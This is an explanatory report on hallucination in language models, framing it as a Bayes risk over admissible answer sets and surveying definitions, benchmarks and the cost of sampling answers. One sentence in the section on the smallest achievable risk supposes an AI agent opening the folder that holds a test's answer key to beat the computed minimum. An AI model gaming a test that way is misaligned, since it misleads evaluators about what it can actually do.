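# Hallucination as a Risk: Admissible Answers, Bayes Risk and the Information a Language Model Has

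## What hallucination means and how an error becomes a risk

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is an output that reads like a normal answer but is false or unsupported by the material it should be based on. The word mostly applies to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A chatbot hallucinates when it makes up someone's birthday or cites a book that doesn't exist.

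For a given question and state of the facts, some answers are acceptable, and a hallucination is any answer that is not. The chance of giving one is a risk in the sense used in statistical decision theory, which studies how to choose well under uncertainty. We can then ask how small that chance could be for any person or machine with the same information.

### A word with several meanings

Engineers first used "hallucination" approvingly. In computer vision, according to Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, it meant filling in plausible detail, as when a program sharpens a coarse image. The unfavourable sense entered language research through machine translation, where Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, applied it to translations "completely untethered from the source material".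 Work on automatic summaries then adopted a stricter test. For Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, a summary contains a hallucination if any part of it lacks support in the document, even if that part is true. In one of their examples, a news article about the London mayoral election never mentions the year, so a summary that adds "2016" contains a hallucination, although the year is correct. Their annotators checked one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles and found hallucinations in more than 70% of them. Over 90% of the material that came from outside the document was also wrong, so checking these summaries against the facts would have caught mostly the same additions as checking them against the document.

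The survey by Ji and colleagues gave the standard definition of hallucination, text that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". This definition fits chatbots poorly because people often ask them questions without supplying a source, and many writers began to check answers against facts about the world instead. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood. They asked a leading open-source model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. OpenAI's post announcing the work, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), gives nearly the same definition, "plausible but false statements".

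Current papers still disagree about what counts as a hallucination. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, distinguish hallucination from falsehood. For them, an answer is a hallucination only if it is inconsistent with the model's training data or the text in the prompt. A model whose training data end in September 2023 is out of date, but not hallucinating, if it names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics after the Paris Games have taken place. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) also uses the training data as its standard. In an example from Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, the prompt states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, the user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who studies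 summarization might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while a researcher who studies open question answering might not, because it is true. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, count only confident errors as hallucinations. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Papers also disagree about "confabulation", which has been proposed as a substitute term. Kim and colleagues reserve it for an error that no rewording of the question corrects, whereas *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses it for wrong answers that vary with irrelevant details, such as the random seed of the run.

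### Facts, query, information and admissible answers

Much of this disagreement is about what to check the answer against. A notation can leave that unspecified and still define everything else exactly.

Let q be the query, the question or instruction that the model receives, and let F be the facts that determine whether an answer is acceptable. The facts may come from a document, a database or the real world, and the source chosen as the standard of truth is called the reference world. The admissible set A(F, q) contains the acceptable answers to q when the facts are F. It is a set because a question often has more than one good answer, and the same answer may be worded in many ways.

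The fourth symbol, I, stands for the information: everything besides the query that the answer may depend on. For a language model this includes the trained weights (the numbers that training has adjusted), other text in the prompt, documents that a search has retrieved, and the results of any tools the model has used. An answer rule is a procedure that turns q and I into an answer. It may involve chance, as it does when a chatbot gives different replies to the same question. If the rule gives the answer a, the hallucination event is

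a ∉ A(F, q),

which reads "the answer is not in the admissible set".

Kalai and colleagues similarly divide all plausible texts into valid ones and errors, and define a model's error rate as the probability that it produces an error. The notation here is closer to that of *Estimating the Hallucination Rate of Generative AI* (2024), which also defines hallucinations as responses outside a set, A(f, x), where x is the query and f is the mechanism that generates true responses. That set need only contain a response from the true mechanism with high probability, say 95%, so up to 5% of genuine responses may fall outside it and count as hallucinations. A(F, q), by contrast, contains every answer that the facts make acceptable, however unusual.

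In a small example, the query q is "Who chairs the committee?" and exactly one of Ada, Ben and Cleo does. F therefore has three possible values, and the admissible set has one member in each case. If Ben is the chair, A(F, q) = {Ben}. Based on the information available, the answerer assigns probabilities of 0.5 to Ada, 0.3 to Ben and 0.2 to Cleo. For now, the answerer must name one of the three.

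### Probabilities for facts and probabilities for text

The three numbers in the example form a probability distribution over answers, which gives every possibility a number between 0 and 1, with the numbers adding up to 1. The committee has a definite chair, so F is uncertain only from the answerer's side, and the numbers describe the position of someone who lacks the fact. A person who attended the vote would put all the probability on one name.

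A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another, and it changes with what is given. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) uses the example of abalone, sea snails whose shells have varying numbers of rings. Among abalone with seven rings, the share of males is above one half. This share is the conditional probability P(male | seven rings), where the vertical bar means "given", whereas the share of males among all abalone is an ordinary probability.

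The conditional distribution that matters most here is the posterior, P(F | q, I), which gives the probabilities of the possible facts after taking the information into account. The prior is the distribution before doing so. The numbers 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are a posterior. They already reflect all the answerer's information, so it would be a mistake to adjust them again for, say, a half-remembered email that was part of that information.

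A language model is itself a probability distribution over text, which is easy to confuse with the posterior. Given an input x, the model assigns a probability p(y | x) to each response y. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, write this as the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model generates one after another. The model's distribution gives how often it would output "Ada", whereas the posterior gives the probability that Ada is the chair. A model could output "Ada" every time even if its information supports her with probability 0.5, because the definitions don't require the two distributions to agree.

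### Loss and risk

To judge an answer from probabilities, decision theory also needs a measure of how bad each outcome would be. A loss function assigns a number to every combination of facts and action, with larger numbers for worse results. *Decision Theoretic Framework* (Kempthorne, 2016), a set of lecture notes, gives the example of an oil prospector who holds the drilling rights to a site and may drill, sell the rights or sell part of them. Drilling a dry site has a loss of 12, selling a site that turns out to contain oil has a loss of 10, and drilling where there is oil has no loss. Selling part of the rights has a loss of 5 or 6, depending on whether there is oil, so it is never the best choice in hindsight, but it avoids the largest losses.

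For hallucination, we start with a much cruder loss. The 0-1 loss is 0 if the answer is in A(F, q) and 1 if it is not. All failures count equally, whether the wrong name goes on an envelope or in a court filing. This is a limitation, but it makes everything that follows simple to interpret.

The expected loss is the average loss, weighted by probability: multiply each possible loss by its chance and add up. Statisticians call this quantity the risk. Under 0-1 loss the sum collapses, because the admissible outcomes contribute nothing and each of the others contributes exactly its own probability. The expected loss is then just the probability of being wrong. For an answer a, given the query and the information, the hallucination risk is

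P(a ∉ A(F, q) | q, I).

In the committee example, the answer "Ada" is wrong if Ben or Cleo is the chair, so its risk is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

If the answer rule involves chance, the probability includes that chance too. Averaging the probability over many queries gives what people usually mean by a model's hallucination rate. Gumaan (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, defines "hallucination risk" this way, as the expected value of an indicator that equals 1 when the model hallucinates and 0 otherwise. Gumaan points out that the result depends as much on the distribution of inputs as on the model. A model that hallucinates on 5% of school geography questions is very different from one that hallucinates on 5% of questions about obscure dissertations.

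The Bayes risk is the smallest hallucination risk that any answer rule can reach with the given information, and its value follows from the posterior. It can be greater than zero. In the abalone example, where only the number of rings is known, the rule that makes the fewest mistakes is to answer "male" for up to eight rings and "female" for nine or more. This rule still errs often, because males and females are nearly equal in number at most ring counts. A more sophisticated program could not do better with the same information.

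### Why a risk suits the problem

Decision theory keeps apart three things that talk of "errors" tends to run together. Kempthorne lists a state of nature, which the statistician does not know, an observation, which depends on that state, and an action. For a language model these correspond to the facts F, the information I and the answer. In everyday terms: what is true, what the answerer knows, and what it says. ("Knows" is shorthand here. It means only that the information is available to the answer rule.)

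Suppose that Ada chairs the committee and the answerer says so. The answer is in the admissible set, so no hallucination has occurred. But the answerer had one chance in two of being wrong, and the same answer, given with the same information, would have been a hallucination if the members had voted for Ben. Some readers will reasonably feel that such a guess is a fault even when it turns out to be right. The risk partly addresses this concern, because it measures how likely the answerer was to be wrong given its information, and so is 0.5 whether Ada or Ben is the chair.

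Separating the three lets us change one while holding the others fixed. If the answerer receives the minutes of the last meeting, the facts stay the same but the posterior shifts, perhaps a great deal. If the information stays the same but the answerer says "Cleo" instead, the risk rises because Cleo was the least likely of the three, not because any knowledge is missing. Counting wrong answers doesn't distinguish an answerer who lacked the minutes from one who had them and ignored them, although the first needs the document and the second needs a better rule for choosing an answer.

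This report uses "admissible" and "Bayes risk" in senses that can differ from those in the statistical literature. In decision theory, "admissible" normally describes a whole procedure. Kempthorne calls a procedure inadmissible if another does at least as well in every state of nature and strictly better in at least one. Here the word describes a single answer and means only "acceptable given the facts". In Kempthorne's notes, every procedure has a Bayes risk, which is its average risk under the prior, and the best procedure minimizes it. Here "Bayes risk" means that minimum, as it does in *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (2020).

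## Which answers count as admissible

The admissible set A(F, q), which may be empty, depends only on the facts and the query, not on the information I. Whether "Ben" is acceptable depends on who chairs the committee and what the user asked, so the same answers are admissible for an answerer who never saw the minutes as for one who has them open.

The difficult part is deciding what goes into the set. Suppose a chatbot answers a tenth of its birthday questions with a season, always the right one. Counting a season as an admissible answer lowers its hallucination rate by ten percentage points without changing the chatbot.

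### Four published versions

The definition in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to this one. Its "acceptable output set map" takes an input string and returns a set of strings, and a language model hallucinates on an input when its output is outside that set. The map has no separate argument for the facts. Suzuki and colleagues fix one ground truth, which they say we will never know completely, and ignore how acceptable answers change over time, so their map is A(F, q) with F held fixed. The sets may contain any strings, because the theorems use nothing about what the strings mean. This makes the theorems more general, but the definition doesn't help someone grade a chatbot's answers.

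Kalai and colleagues divide the responses to each prompt c into a set of valid responses, V_c, and a set of errors, E_c. A single falsehood makes a response an error, even in a biography that is otherwise right. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, they also assume that each fact can be written in only one way. If the format is day and month, V_c contains the true date and "I don't know" (whether a refusal belongs there is a separate dispute), and E_c contains the other 364 dates. "Sometime in autumn" is in neither set, because the format excludes it. Their lower bound on the error rate subtracts the ratio of valid responses to errors, here 2/364 or about 0.005, so the bound would weaken if many more answers counted as valid.

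The high-probability set in *Estimating the Hallucination Rate of Generative AI* has an exact form. If Y is a response to the query x from the true mechanism f, a (1−ε)-likely set is any set A that satisfies

P(Y ∈ A | f, x) ≥ 1 − ε.

In the paper's example, Y is a number that follows a bell curve, and ε is 0.05. The admissible set runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile, or about 1.96 standard deviations either side of the mean. Even a model that sampled from the true distribution of Y would hallucinate 5% of the time. The inequality also allows a set that leaves out a narrow band around the mean containing 5% of the probability, which would make the most likely value a hallucination. The paper avoids this by keeping the responses with the highest probability. That makes sense for noisy measurements, but less sense for names and dates, where a correct answer in an unusual wording could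 be improbable enough to fall outside the set.

Liu and colleagues judge the separate claims in an answer. An evaluator using their scheme first specifies a reference world, which consists of possible states, possible histories (such as instructions, dialogue and logs) and rules about which of these can go together. A view function selects the part of that world that the model can see. A conflict policy ranks the sources in case they disagree, for instance by letting a database override text in the prompt. Given all this, a truth function labels every claim true, false or unknown, and an answer is a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false. If C(y) stands for the claims in an answer y, the corresponding admissible set is

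A(F, q) = {y : no claim in C(y) is false},

where F now includes the state, the history and the conflict policy. The view belongs with the information I, since it is part of what the answer may depend on. Claims with the verdict "unknown" don't count against an answer.

Taken literally, this rule makes "Paris is in France" an admissible answer to "Who chairs the committee?" Liu and colleagues class a failure to follow instructions as a different kind of error, which is reasonable for diagnosing what went wrong. But a model could then reduce its hallucination risk to zero by stating truisms. For A(F, q) to be useful in measuring risk, an admissible answer must also respond to the query.

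### Sherlock Holmes in two reference worlds

In Liu and colleagues' example, the passage in the prompt gives Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street. The model's reply is that Holmes is fictional and has no real address.

If the passage is the reference world and no outside knowledge may override it, the claim that Holmes has no address is false, because it contradicts the passage. The claim that he is fictional is unknown, because the passage doesn't mention it. One false claim is enough to make the reply a hallucination. If the real world is the reference instead, both claims are true and the reply is admissible. A summarization researcher would want the reply "221B Baker Street", which is admissible when the passage is the reference. Read literally, it is a hallucination when the real world is the reference, since no such person lives there.

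The model receives the same passage and question in both cases and gives the same reply. Only the evaluator's choice of standard differs. A careful answerer could sometimes satisfy both standards, for example with "In the stories, he lives at 221B Baker Street," which is true of the real world and doesn't contradict the passage.

Sometimes the query itself determines which answers are admissible. In an example from Bang and colleagues, a document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. The user asks where the Games took place "according to the doc", and the model answers Paris. The answer is true but still a hallucination, because the user named the document as the standard. The Holmes question specifies no standard, so the evaluator has to supply one.

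Evaluators can also write the policy into a test. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from chess positions, command-line sessions and gridworlds, which are simple game maps made of squares. A program has access to the full state of each world and can label answers automatically. Some gridworld levels contain notice-boards that contradict what the player has already observed, and the policy is that the player's observations take precedence. The models consistently followed the notices, so their answers were wrong under this policy, but they would have been right under one that gave the notices precedence.

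### Why not just compare answers with the ground truth?

Liu and colleagues raise this objection themselves. Most question-answering tests come with a list of right answers, and a grader only has to check whether the response is on it.

Checking a response against such a list is the simplest case of claim-by-claim checking. The whole response y counts as a single claim, "the answer to q is y", which is true if y is on the list and false otherwise. The response then contains a false claim exactly when it is not on the list, so the two methods give the same verdict. In this special case the reference world is fixed, and the truth function only looks up the answer.

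In reply to the objection, Liu and colleagues point to settings in which the right answer depends on what has happened so far. For example, a program playing an adventure game might output "I can see the object." Whether that is true may depend on the program having picked up a lamp or opened a door, so a fixed answer can't be right in every situation.

This is a good argument against using a fixed list of answers, but it doesn't rule out using sets. For any particular state and history, the answers without false claims still form a set, and A(F, q) can change with F as long as F includes the lamp and the door. Checking individual claims also gives a practical way to test answers that nobody listed in advance, and records which part of an answer was false. But someone has to divide the answer into claims. Liu and colleagues concede that there is no neutral way to do this and leave it to whoever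 designs the test.

### Several right answers, and vague ones

When a question has several correct answers, a grader who leaves one out of the set will count it as a hallucination. It can be hard to tell which answers belong. In *Estimating the Hallucination Rate of Generative AI*, a language model had to label a news item about British canoeists, after examples that used only the labels World, Sports, Business and Science. Six of its 24 responses were wrong, and three of those six were "Olympics". That label may well describe the story, but it is admissible only if the task is to describe the item rather than to choose one of the four labels.

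It is harder to decide whether a vague answer is admissible. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, asked ChatGPT several times when Mark Bils was born. The responses included "March 22, 1958", "May 19, 1958" and "August 15, 1958". Bils was born on December 1, 1958, so all three dates were wrong, but "1958" would have been right. Standard tests compare a response with reference answers at one level of detail, usually the finest, so they would mark "1958" wrong too.

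If the admissible set includes every true answer, however vague, a model can avoid all risk by giving a vague enough answer. In the committee example, "Ada" has a risk of 0.5. "Ada or Ben" is false only if Cleo is the chair, so its risk is 0.2. "Ada, Ben or Cleo" has a risk of zero but gives the user no information. In general, if one answer implies a vaguer one, the vaguer answer is true whenever the first is, so its risk can't be higher. But excluding every vague answer would mean labeling true statements as hallucinations.

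Yona and colleagues try to avoid both extremes with an ordered list of answers. For "Where was Fiona Lewis born?" the list runs from Westcliff-on-Sea to Essex to England. A response counts as accurate if it matches any level. It also gets a separate informativeness score, exp(−λ(i − 1)), where i is the level it matches and λ controls how quickly the score falls with each level. If λ is 0.7, England scores about a quarter as much as Westcliff-on-Sea. "Earth" doesn't belong on the list because anyone could give that answer without knowing who Lewis is. An admissible answer should tell the user something about the subject that the wording of the question doesn't already give away.

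The choice makes a large difference in practice. Yona and colleagues prepared such lists for 12,452 questions and tested a method that samples several responses and answers with what they have in common. The method raised accuracy by nearly 20 percentage points on average when coarser answers counted. Many of the models' errors were evidently of the Bils kind, where a specific detail was wrong but the year or region was correct.

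Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, apply the same idea to individual claims in long texts. In one of their examples, Google's chatbot Bard, at its first public demonstration, credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. The statement would have been true without the words "very first". They measure the information in a claim by how far it narrows down the possibilities. For example, "born in London" narrows all people down to those born there. A grader can then record separately that an answer is true and that it contains little information, which isn't possible with a single yes-or-no boundary.

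### Ambiguous questions and false presuppositions

An ambiguous question has different right answers depending on how it is read. In an example from *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), the valid answers to a question about a number of levels are 256 (the total) and 21 (the number before the difficulty stops rising).

One option is to admit the right answer to every reasonable reading of a question. The answer 21 is then formally admissible even if the user wanted the total. If a yes-or-no question has one reading that makes "yes" correct and another that makes "no" correct, neither answer can be wrong. According to the paper, this is why ambiguous questions were the easy cases in one of its datasets.

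The alternative is to admit only answers to the question the user had in mind. The user's intention then becomes part of F. Someone who knew everything about the game could still give a wrong answer by misjudging what the user meant. Kalai and colleagues describe a user who asks about phones, meaning land lines, and gets an answer about cellphones. This can't be an error under their definition, which depends only on the prompt and the response.

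If intentions count, "Do you mean the total?" should be admissible too, since it may be the best available reply. Models don't seem to give this kind of reply often enough. According to *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), they tend to choose an arbitrary reading, and common measures of their uncertainty are lower for ambiguous questions than for questions they get wrong. A test that accepts every reading would not detect the problem.

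Some questions rest on a mistake and have no direct answer. Liu and colleagues use a prompt that places Freedonia on the east coast above New York and asks for its capital. According to a retrieved document, Freedonia is a fictional country from the 1933 film *Duck Soup* and has no real capital. If an answer must name the capital, the admissible set is empty, so every answer is a hallucination and the risk is 1 whatever the model does. Suzuki and colleagues rule out empty sets and use an example from mathematics to show why this is not very restrictive. The standard axioms of set theory can neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets. If the question is whether the hypothesis is true, neither "yes" nor "no" is admissible, but "It can be neither proved nor disproved" is, at least if the answer names the axioms. Similarly, an admissible answer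 about Freedonia's capital is that the country is fictional.

Sources differ on how far an admissible answer must correct a user's mistaken assumption. Under the grading instructions in *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), a response passes if it challenges the assumption, explicitly or implicitly, and fails if it continues as if the assumption were true. Liu and colleagues' rule can be more lenient. In their example, the model adds that Freedonia, a fictional country, has two million people, and this claim is labelled "unknown" because no document gives a population. If the user had asked only for the population, the answer "two million" would not be a hallucination under this rule, because it contains no false claim. It would fail under the *Authority Bias* instructions because it goes along with the mistake. The two rules agree if an answer's assumptions count among its claims,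 since "Freedonia is a real country" is false.

The correction must also be inadmissible when the question's assumption is true. "Ada never chaired the committee" is a good answer to "When did Ada step down?" only if Ada never chaired it. This matters because Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found that methods that do better on questions with false assumptions tend to do worse on ordinary questions. The methods' weak fact-checking also rejects true assumptions. False assumptions are far more common in many benchmarks than in people's real questions, which makes these methods look better than they are.

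### Facts that change

A model whose training ended before the Paris Games may still name Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics host. Whether that answer is admissible depends on the date of F. It is inadmissible if F contains the facts at the time the user asks. Bang and colleagues instead use the training data as the reference world, which makes the answer admissible.

They defend it on practical grounds. Teaching a model to decline when unsure can stop it from inventing things, but the model needs new information to learn about Paris. A developer choosing a remedy therefore has reason to count the two faults separately, even though the user who asked where the Games were got a wrong answer either way.

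The training data are an awkward standard, however. Bang and colleagues don't count an answer as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. If two old web pages in the data disagree about a date, both dates are admissible. Outsiders often can't see the training data either, so to write their test questions, Bang and colleagues had to assume that most advanced models had trained on Wikipedia. Liu and colleagues suggest a dated reference, such as a particular snapshot of Wikipedia. Anyone can then check a verdict, but the test measures agreement with the snapshot, including its mistakes.

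### Hedged answers

Suppose Ben chairs the committee and the model says "Probably Ada." Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, count only confident errors as hallucinations. If the hedge is appropriate, they would call this answer "a hypothesis offered for consideration".

This is partly right, because a listener who hears "probably" knows to check. But "probably Ada" is a statement about the evidence, so it isn't false just because Ben is the chair. To judge it, we need to know what information the answerer had, and A(F, q) doesn't depend on that. In the committee example, Ada's probability is exactly 0.5, so "probably Ada" is a slight overstatement if it means "more likely than not". "Most likely Ada" would be accurate.

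Liu and colleagues warn against treating "X is true" and "X is likely true" as the same claim. They leave vague hedges outside their framework but would include a statement such as "X is 70% likely", which they regard as falsifiable. But a single case can't falsify it. If Ben is the chair, it may still have been reasonable to say that Ada was 70% likely to be. Only a long series of such forecasts would show whether the percentages were accurate.

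Yona, Geva and Matias instead compare the hedge with the model's behaviour. A model should sound sure if it would probably give the same answer when asked again, and unsure if it would probably give a conflicting one. By this standard, a model that outputs "Ada" every time should give that answer without a hedge, even if its information supports her with probability 0.5. They also recognize that hedging everything doesn't help, because readers can't tell which answers to doubt. If any hedge made an answer admissible, a model could put "probably" in front of every sentence and never count as hallucinating.

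To keep A(F, q) dependent only on the facts and the query, we have to ignore the hedge and judge "probably Ada" as "Ada". This gives no credit for honest caution, which is a loss, but it also prevents a model from making a wrong answer admissible by hedging it.

### Claims that are unsupported but true

A reference text may not mention something that an answer adds. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, separate two rules for such cases. Reference faithfulness, the test that Maynez and colleagues used for summaries, requires the reference to support every claim. Under factual correctness, an answer fails only if it contradicts the reference or contains a specific detail that is untrue. If the document is the whole reference world, Liu and colleagues' scheme gives a third result, because a claim that the document neither supports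 nor contradicts is unknown. If the reference is accurate, the three rules treat a claim as follows.

| Claim in the answer | Faithfulness | Factual correctness | Document as reference world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by the reference | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Contradicted by the reference | Hallucination | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| Not mentioned, but true | Hallucination | Acceptable | Acceptable (unknown) |
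| Specific detail, not mentioned and false | Hallucination | Hallucination | Acceptable (unknown) |

The last cell looks like a mistake because an invented detail is not rejected. An evaluator can reject it by adding a rule that the document is complete, so that anything missing from it counts as false. But the evaluator would then also reject true additions, which is the faithfulness standard again.

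The difference between the first two rules is large in practice. Valjakka and colleagues collected 900 answers from three small models to questions with short reference answers. A human annotator labelled them all for factual correctness and judged 51% of the 300 answers from one model, Mistral-7B, to be hallucinations. GPT-5.4, used as an automatic grader, labelled 99% of the same 300 answers as hallucinations when its instructions were based on faithfulness, and 59% when they were based on factual correctness. Claude Opus 4.7 was close to the human figure under both sets of instructions, at 54% and 52% respectively, so graders can differ a great deal in how strictly they apply the same wording. In a separate check with GPT-5-mini, the researchers varied the rule and the structure of the instructions independently and found that the rule accounted for the improvement.

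Which rule is right depends on the purpose. A lawyer who asks for a summary of a contract doesn't want information from outside it, even if that information is true. But someone who asks a general question has no reason to object to a correct extra detail.

Factual correctness has its own weakness when the reference answer is wrong. Taken literally, Valjakka and colleagues' formula then admits no direct answer, because it rejects the true answer for contradicting the reference and the false answer for being false. In practice, their annotators checked the reference first and consulted other sources only if it didn't settle the matter, so an answer that repeated the reference's mistake would probably have passed. Bang and colleagues found incorrect reference answers in TruthfulQA, one of the three question sets that Valjakka and colleagues used.

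## The smallest achievable risk

Someone must name the committee's chair, who is Ada with probability 0.5, Ben with probability 0.3 and Cleo with probability 0.2. Without more information, they have at least a 0.5 chance of being wrong, whatever rule they use. The proof is short and applies to any query once an evaluator has decided which answers are admissible.

### The best answer to each query

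The posterior admissibility of an answer y is

α(y) = P(y ∈ A(F, q) | q, I),

the probability, given the query and the information, that y is acceptable. To find it, add up the posterior probabilities of all the states of the facts in which y is admissible. The risk of giving y is then 1 − α(y).

Now take any answer rule, and let w(y) be the probability that it outputs y when it receives q and I. A rule that always gives the same answer has w(y) = 1 for that answer and 0 for the rest. We assume that the answer depends on the facts only through q and I. Any chance that the rule uses, such as a random number generator, then has no connection with F, so we can multiply probabilities. The rule outputs y and is wrong with probability w(y)(1 − α(y)), and its total risk is

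Σ_y w(y)(1 − α(y)).

The weights w(y) add up to 1, so this is a weighted average of the risks of the individual answers, and it can't be lower than the smallest of those risks. So no rule has a risk below 1 − max_y α(y). A rule reaches that minimum by always giving an answer with the highest posterior admissibility, and it can give either answer if two tie.

For a whole population of queries, we average over q and I:

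Bayes risk = E[1 − max_y P(y ∈ A(F, q) | q, I)].

If the best answer has a posterior admissibility of 0.5 for half the queries and 0.9 for the other half, the Bayes risk is 0.3. The best rule overall gives the best answer in each case, because the answer to one query doesn't change the risk on another. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) states that, for losses in general, a rule minimizes the average loss if and only if it minimizes the posterior expected loss in every case, apart from cases whose total probability is zero.

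When exactly one of G answers is right, the most likely answer has a probability of at least 1/G. The Bayes risk is therefore at most 1 − 1/G, as *Bounds on the Bayes Error Given Moments* (2011) points out. For three candidates, that is two thirds. The formula for the Bayes risk also assumes that some answer has the highest posterior admissibility. This is true if the number of possible answers is finite, as it is for any chatbot with a limit on the length of its replies. Without a limit, increasingly vague answers might approach certainty without reaching it.

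We assumed that the answers depend on the facts only through the information I, and this can fail in practice. Suppose an AI agent is taking a test and can open the folder that holds the answer key. If we leave the key out of I, the agent can beat the minimum we calculated. If we include the key in I, the formula gives a lower minimum.

### What sampling costs

Always answering "Ada" has a risk of 0.50. Suppose the answerer instead draws a name from the posterior, and so says "Ada" half the time, "Ben" 30% of the time and "Cleo" 20% of the time. The answer is right if the name drawn happens to be the chair's, so the risk is

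1 − 0.25 − 0.09 − 0.04 = 0.62.

Chatbots usually choose their words by random draws. A model whose distribution over answers matched the posterior exactly would therefore be wrong 62% of the time on questions like this one, 12 percentage points more than necessary.

When there is one correct answer, however, sampling from the posterior never costs more than twice the Bayes risk. Let p_1, …, p_n be the posterior probabilities of the answers and m the largest of them, so that the Bayes risk is 1 − m. The sum of the squares is at least m², because m² is one of its terms. Therefore

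1 − Σ p_i² ≤ 1 − m² = (1 − m)(1 + m) ≤ 2(1 − m),

where the last step uses the fact that m is at most 1. Averaging both ends over all queries gives the same bound for the population.

Sampling has almost exactly twice the risk of the best answer when the answerer is nearly sure. If two answers have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the better one has a risk of 0.01 and sampling has a risk of 0.0198. If all the answers are equally likely, the two risks are equal. Sampling never has a lower risk than the best answer, which also follows from a lemma in *Learning to Bound the Multi-class Bayes Error* (2018). By that lemma, 1 − m is at most the sampling risk, which is the probability that two independent draws from the same distribution differ.

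The same arithmetic explains an old result about classification. The nearest-neighbour method labels a new case by copying the label of the most similar case on record. With enough records, the most similar case is nearly identical to the new one, so copying its label is like drawing one independently from the conditional distribution of labels. Cover and Hart showed that, with two labels, the method's error approaches a value no greater than 2R(1 − R), where R is the Bayes risk. Their proof placed conditions on the data, and Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, proved the result for all distributions.

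Philosophers and statisticians have long argued about whether it ever makes sense to act at random. Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, sets out the standard case against it, a more general form of the averaging argument above. The expected value of a random mixture of actions is the average of their expected values, so it can't be higher than that of the best action in the mixture. Suzuki and colleagues restrict their theory to models that always give the same answer to the same input, partly because an answerer who wants to avoid hallucinations should give the best answer it has. They leave open what happens when users also want variety, as they might when asking for a poem.

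Icard also describes cases in which randomizing helps. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who learns your strategy before choosing, playing at random is best. The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the relevant fact, here the opponent's move, doesn't depend on your strategy.

In another of Icard's cases, randomness helps an agent by changing what it remembers. The agent watches a series of coin tosses and must guess whether the coin lands heads with probability 0.99 or 0.9, but it can remember only its current guess. The best method without randomness is to start with 0.99 and switch permanently to 0.9 at the first tail. After 500 tosses this is barely better than chance, because by then even the 0.99 coin has almost certainly produced a tail. An agent that also switches back with a probability of about 0.03 whenever it sees a head is right about 77% of the time.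 This is consistent with the proof, which takes the agent's information I as given. The random switching affects that information, but the agent still gives one definite answer for each state of its memory.

### When several answers are admissible

The three probabilities for the chair add up to 1 because exactly one name is right, but posterior admissibilities don't always do so. Suppose the user asks for the name of any one member of a subcommittee, and the information leaves three possibilities.

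| Members, all of them admissible answers | Probability |
|---|---|
| Ada and Dan | 0.40 |
| Ben and Dan | 0.35 |
| Cleo | 0.25 |

Ada is an admissible answer with probability 0.40, Ben with 0.35 and Cleo with 0.25. Dan is admissible in the first two cases, so his figure is 0.40 + 0.35 = 0.75. The four numbers add up to 1.75, which is the expected number of admissible answers. (The total would be below 1 if there was usually no admissible answer at all.)

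The best answer is Dan, with a risk of 0.25. An answerer might instead settle on the most likely membership, Ada and Dan, and name Ada. She belongs to no other possible membership, so that answer would be wrong 60% of the time. Working out what is most likely true and reporting part of it is therefore not the best way to avoid hallucinations.

The bound on how much sampling can raise the risk also fails here. Suppose there are 100 equally likely memberships, each made up of Dan and one person who appears in none of the others. Naming Dan has no risk, while drawing a membership at random and naming its other member has a risk of 0.99.

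Different wordings of the same answer raise a similar problem, because a language model assigns probabilities to strings of text. A model might spread a probability of 0.5 over twenty ways of naming Ada and give 0.3 to the single string "Ben", which would be its most probable output. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026), in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, avoid this by converting each sampled reply into the label it expresses before comparing frequencies. They prove that, under 0-1 loss, the most frequent label is the best choice and its risk is 1 minus its share of the replies. However, this calculation uses only the probabilities of replies, so a model that always named Ada would have a calculated risk of zero even if someone else was the chair.

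### Other losses give other answers

The formula depends on the 0-1 loss. Suppose a company was founded in either 1900 or 1920, with equal probability, and the answerer has to give a single year. Under 0-1 loss, both years have a risk of 0.5, and any other year is certain to be wrong. Now let the loss be the square of the error in years. The expected loss for a guess c is

0.5(c − 1900)² + 0.5(c − 1920)² = (c − 1910)² + 100,

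which is smallest when c is 1910. That answer has an expected loss of 100, against 200 for 1900 or 1920, but it can't be right. Squared error makes sense for someone who wants to limit how far off the answer could be. A reader who wants the founding year would call 1910 a hallucination.

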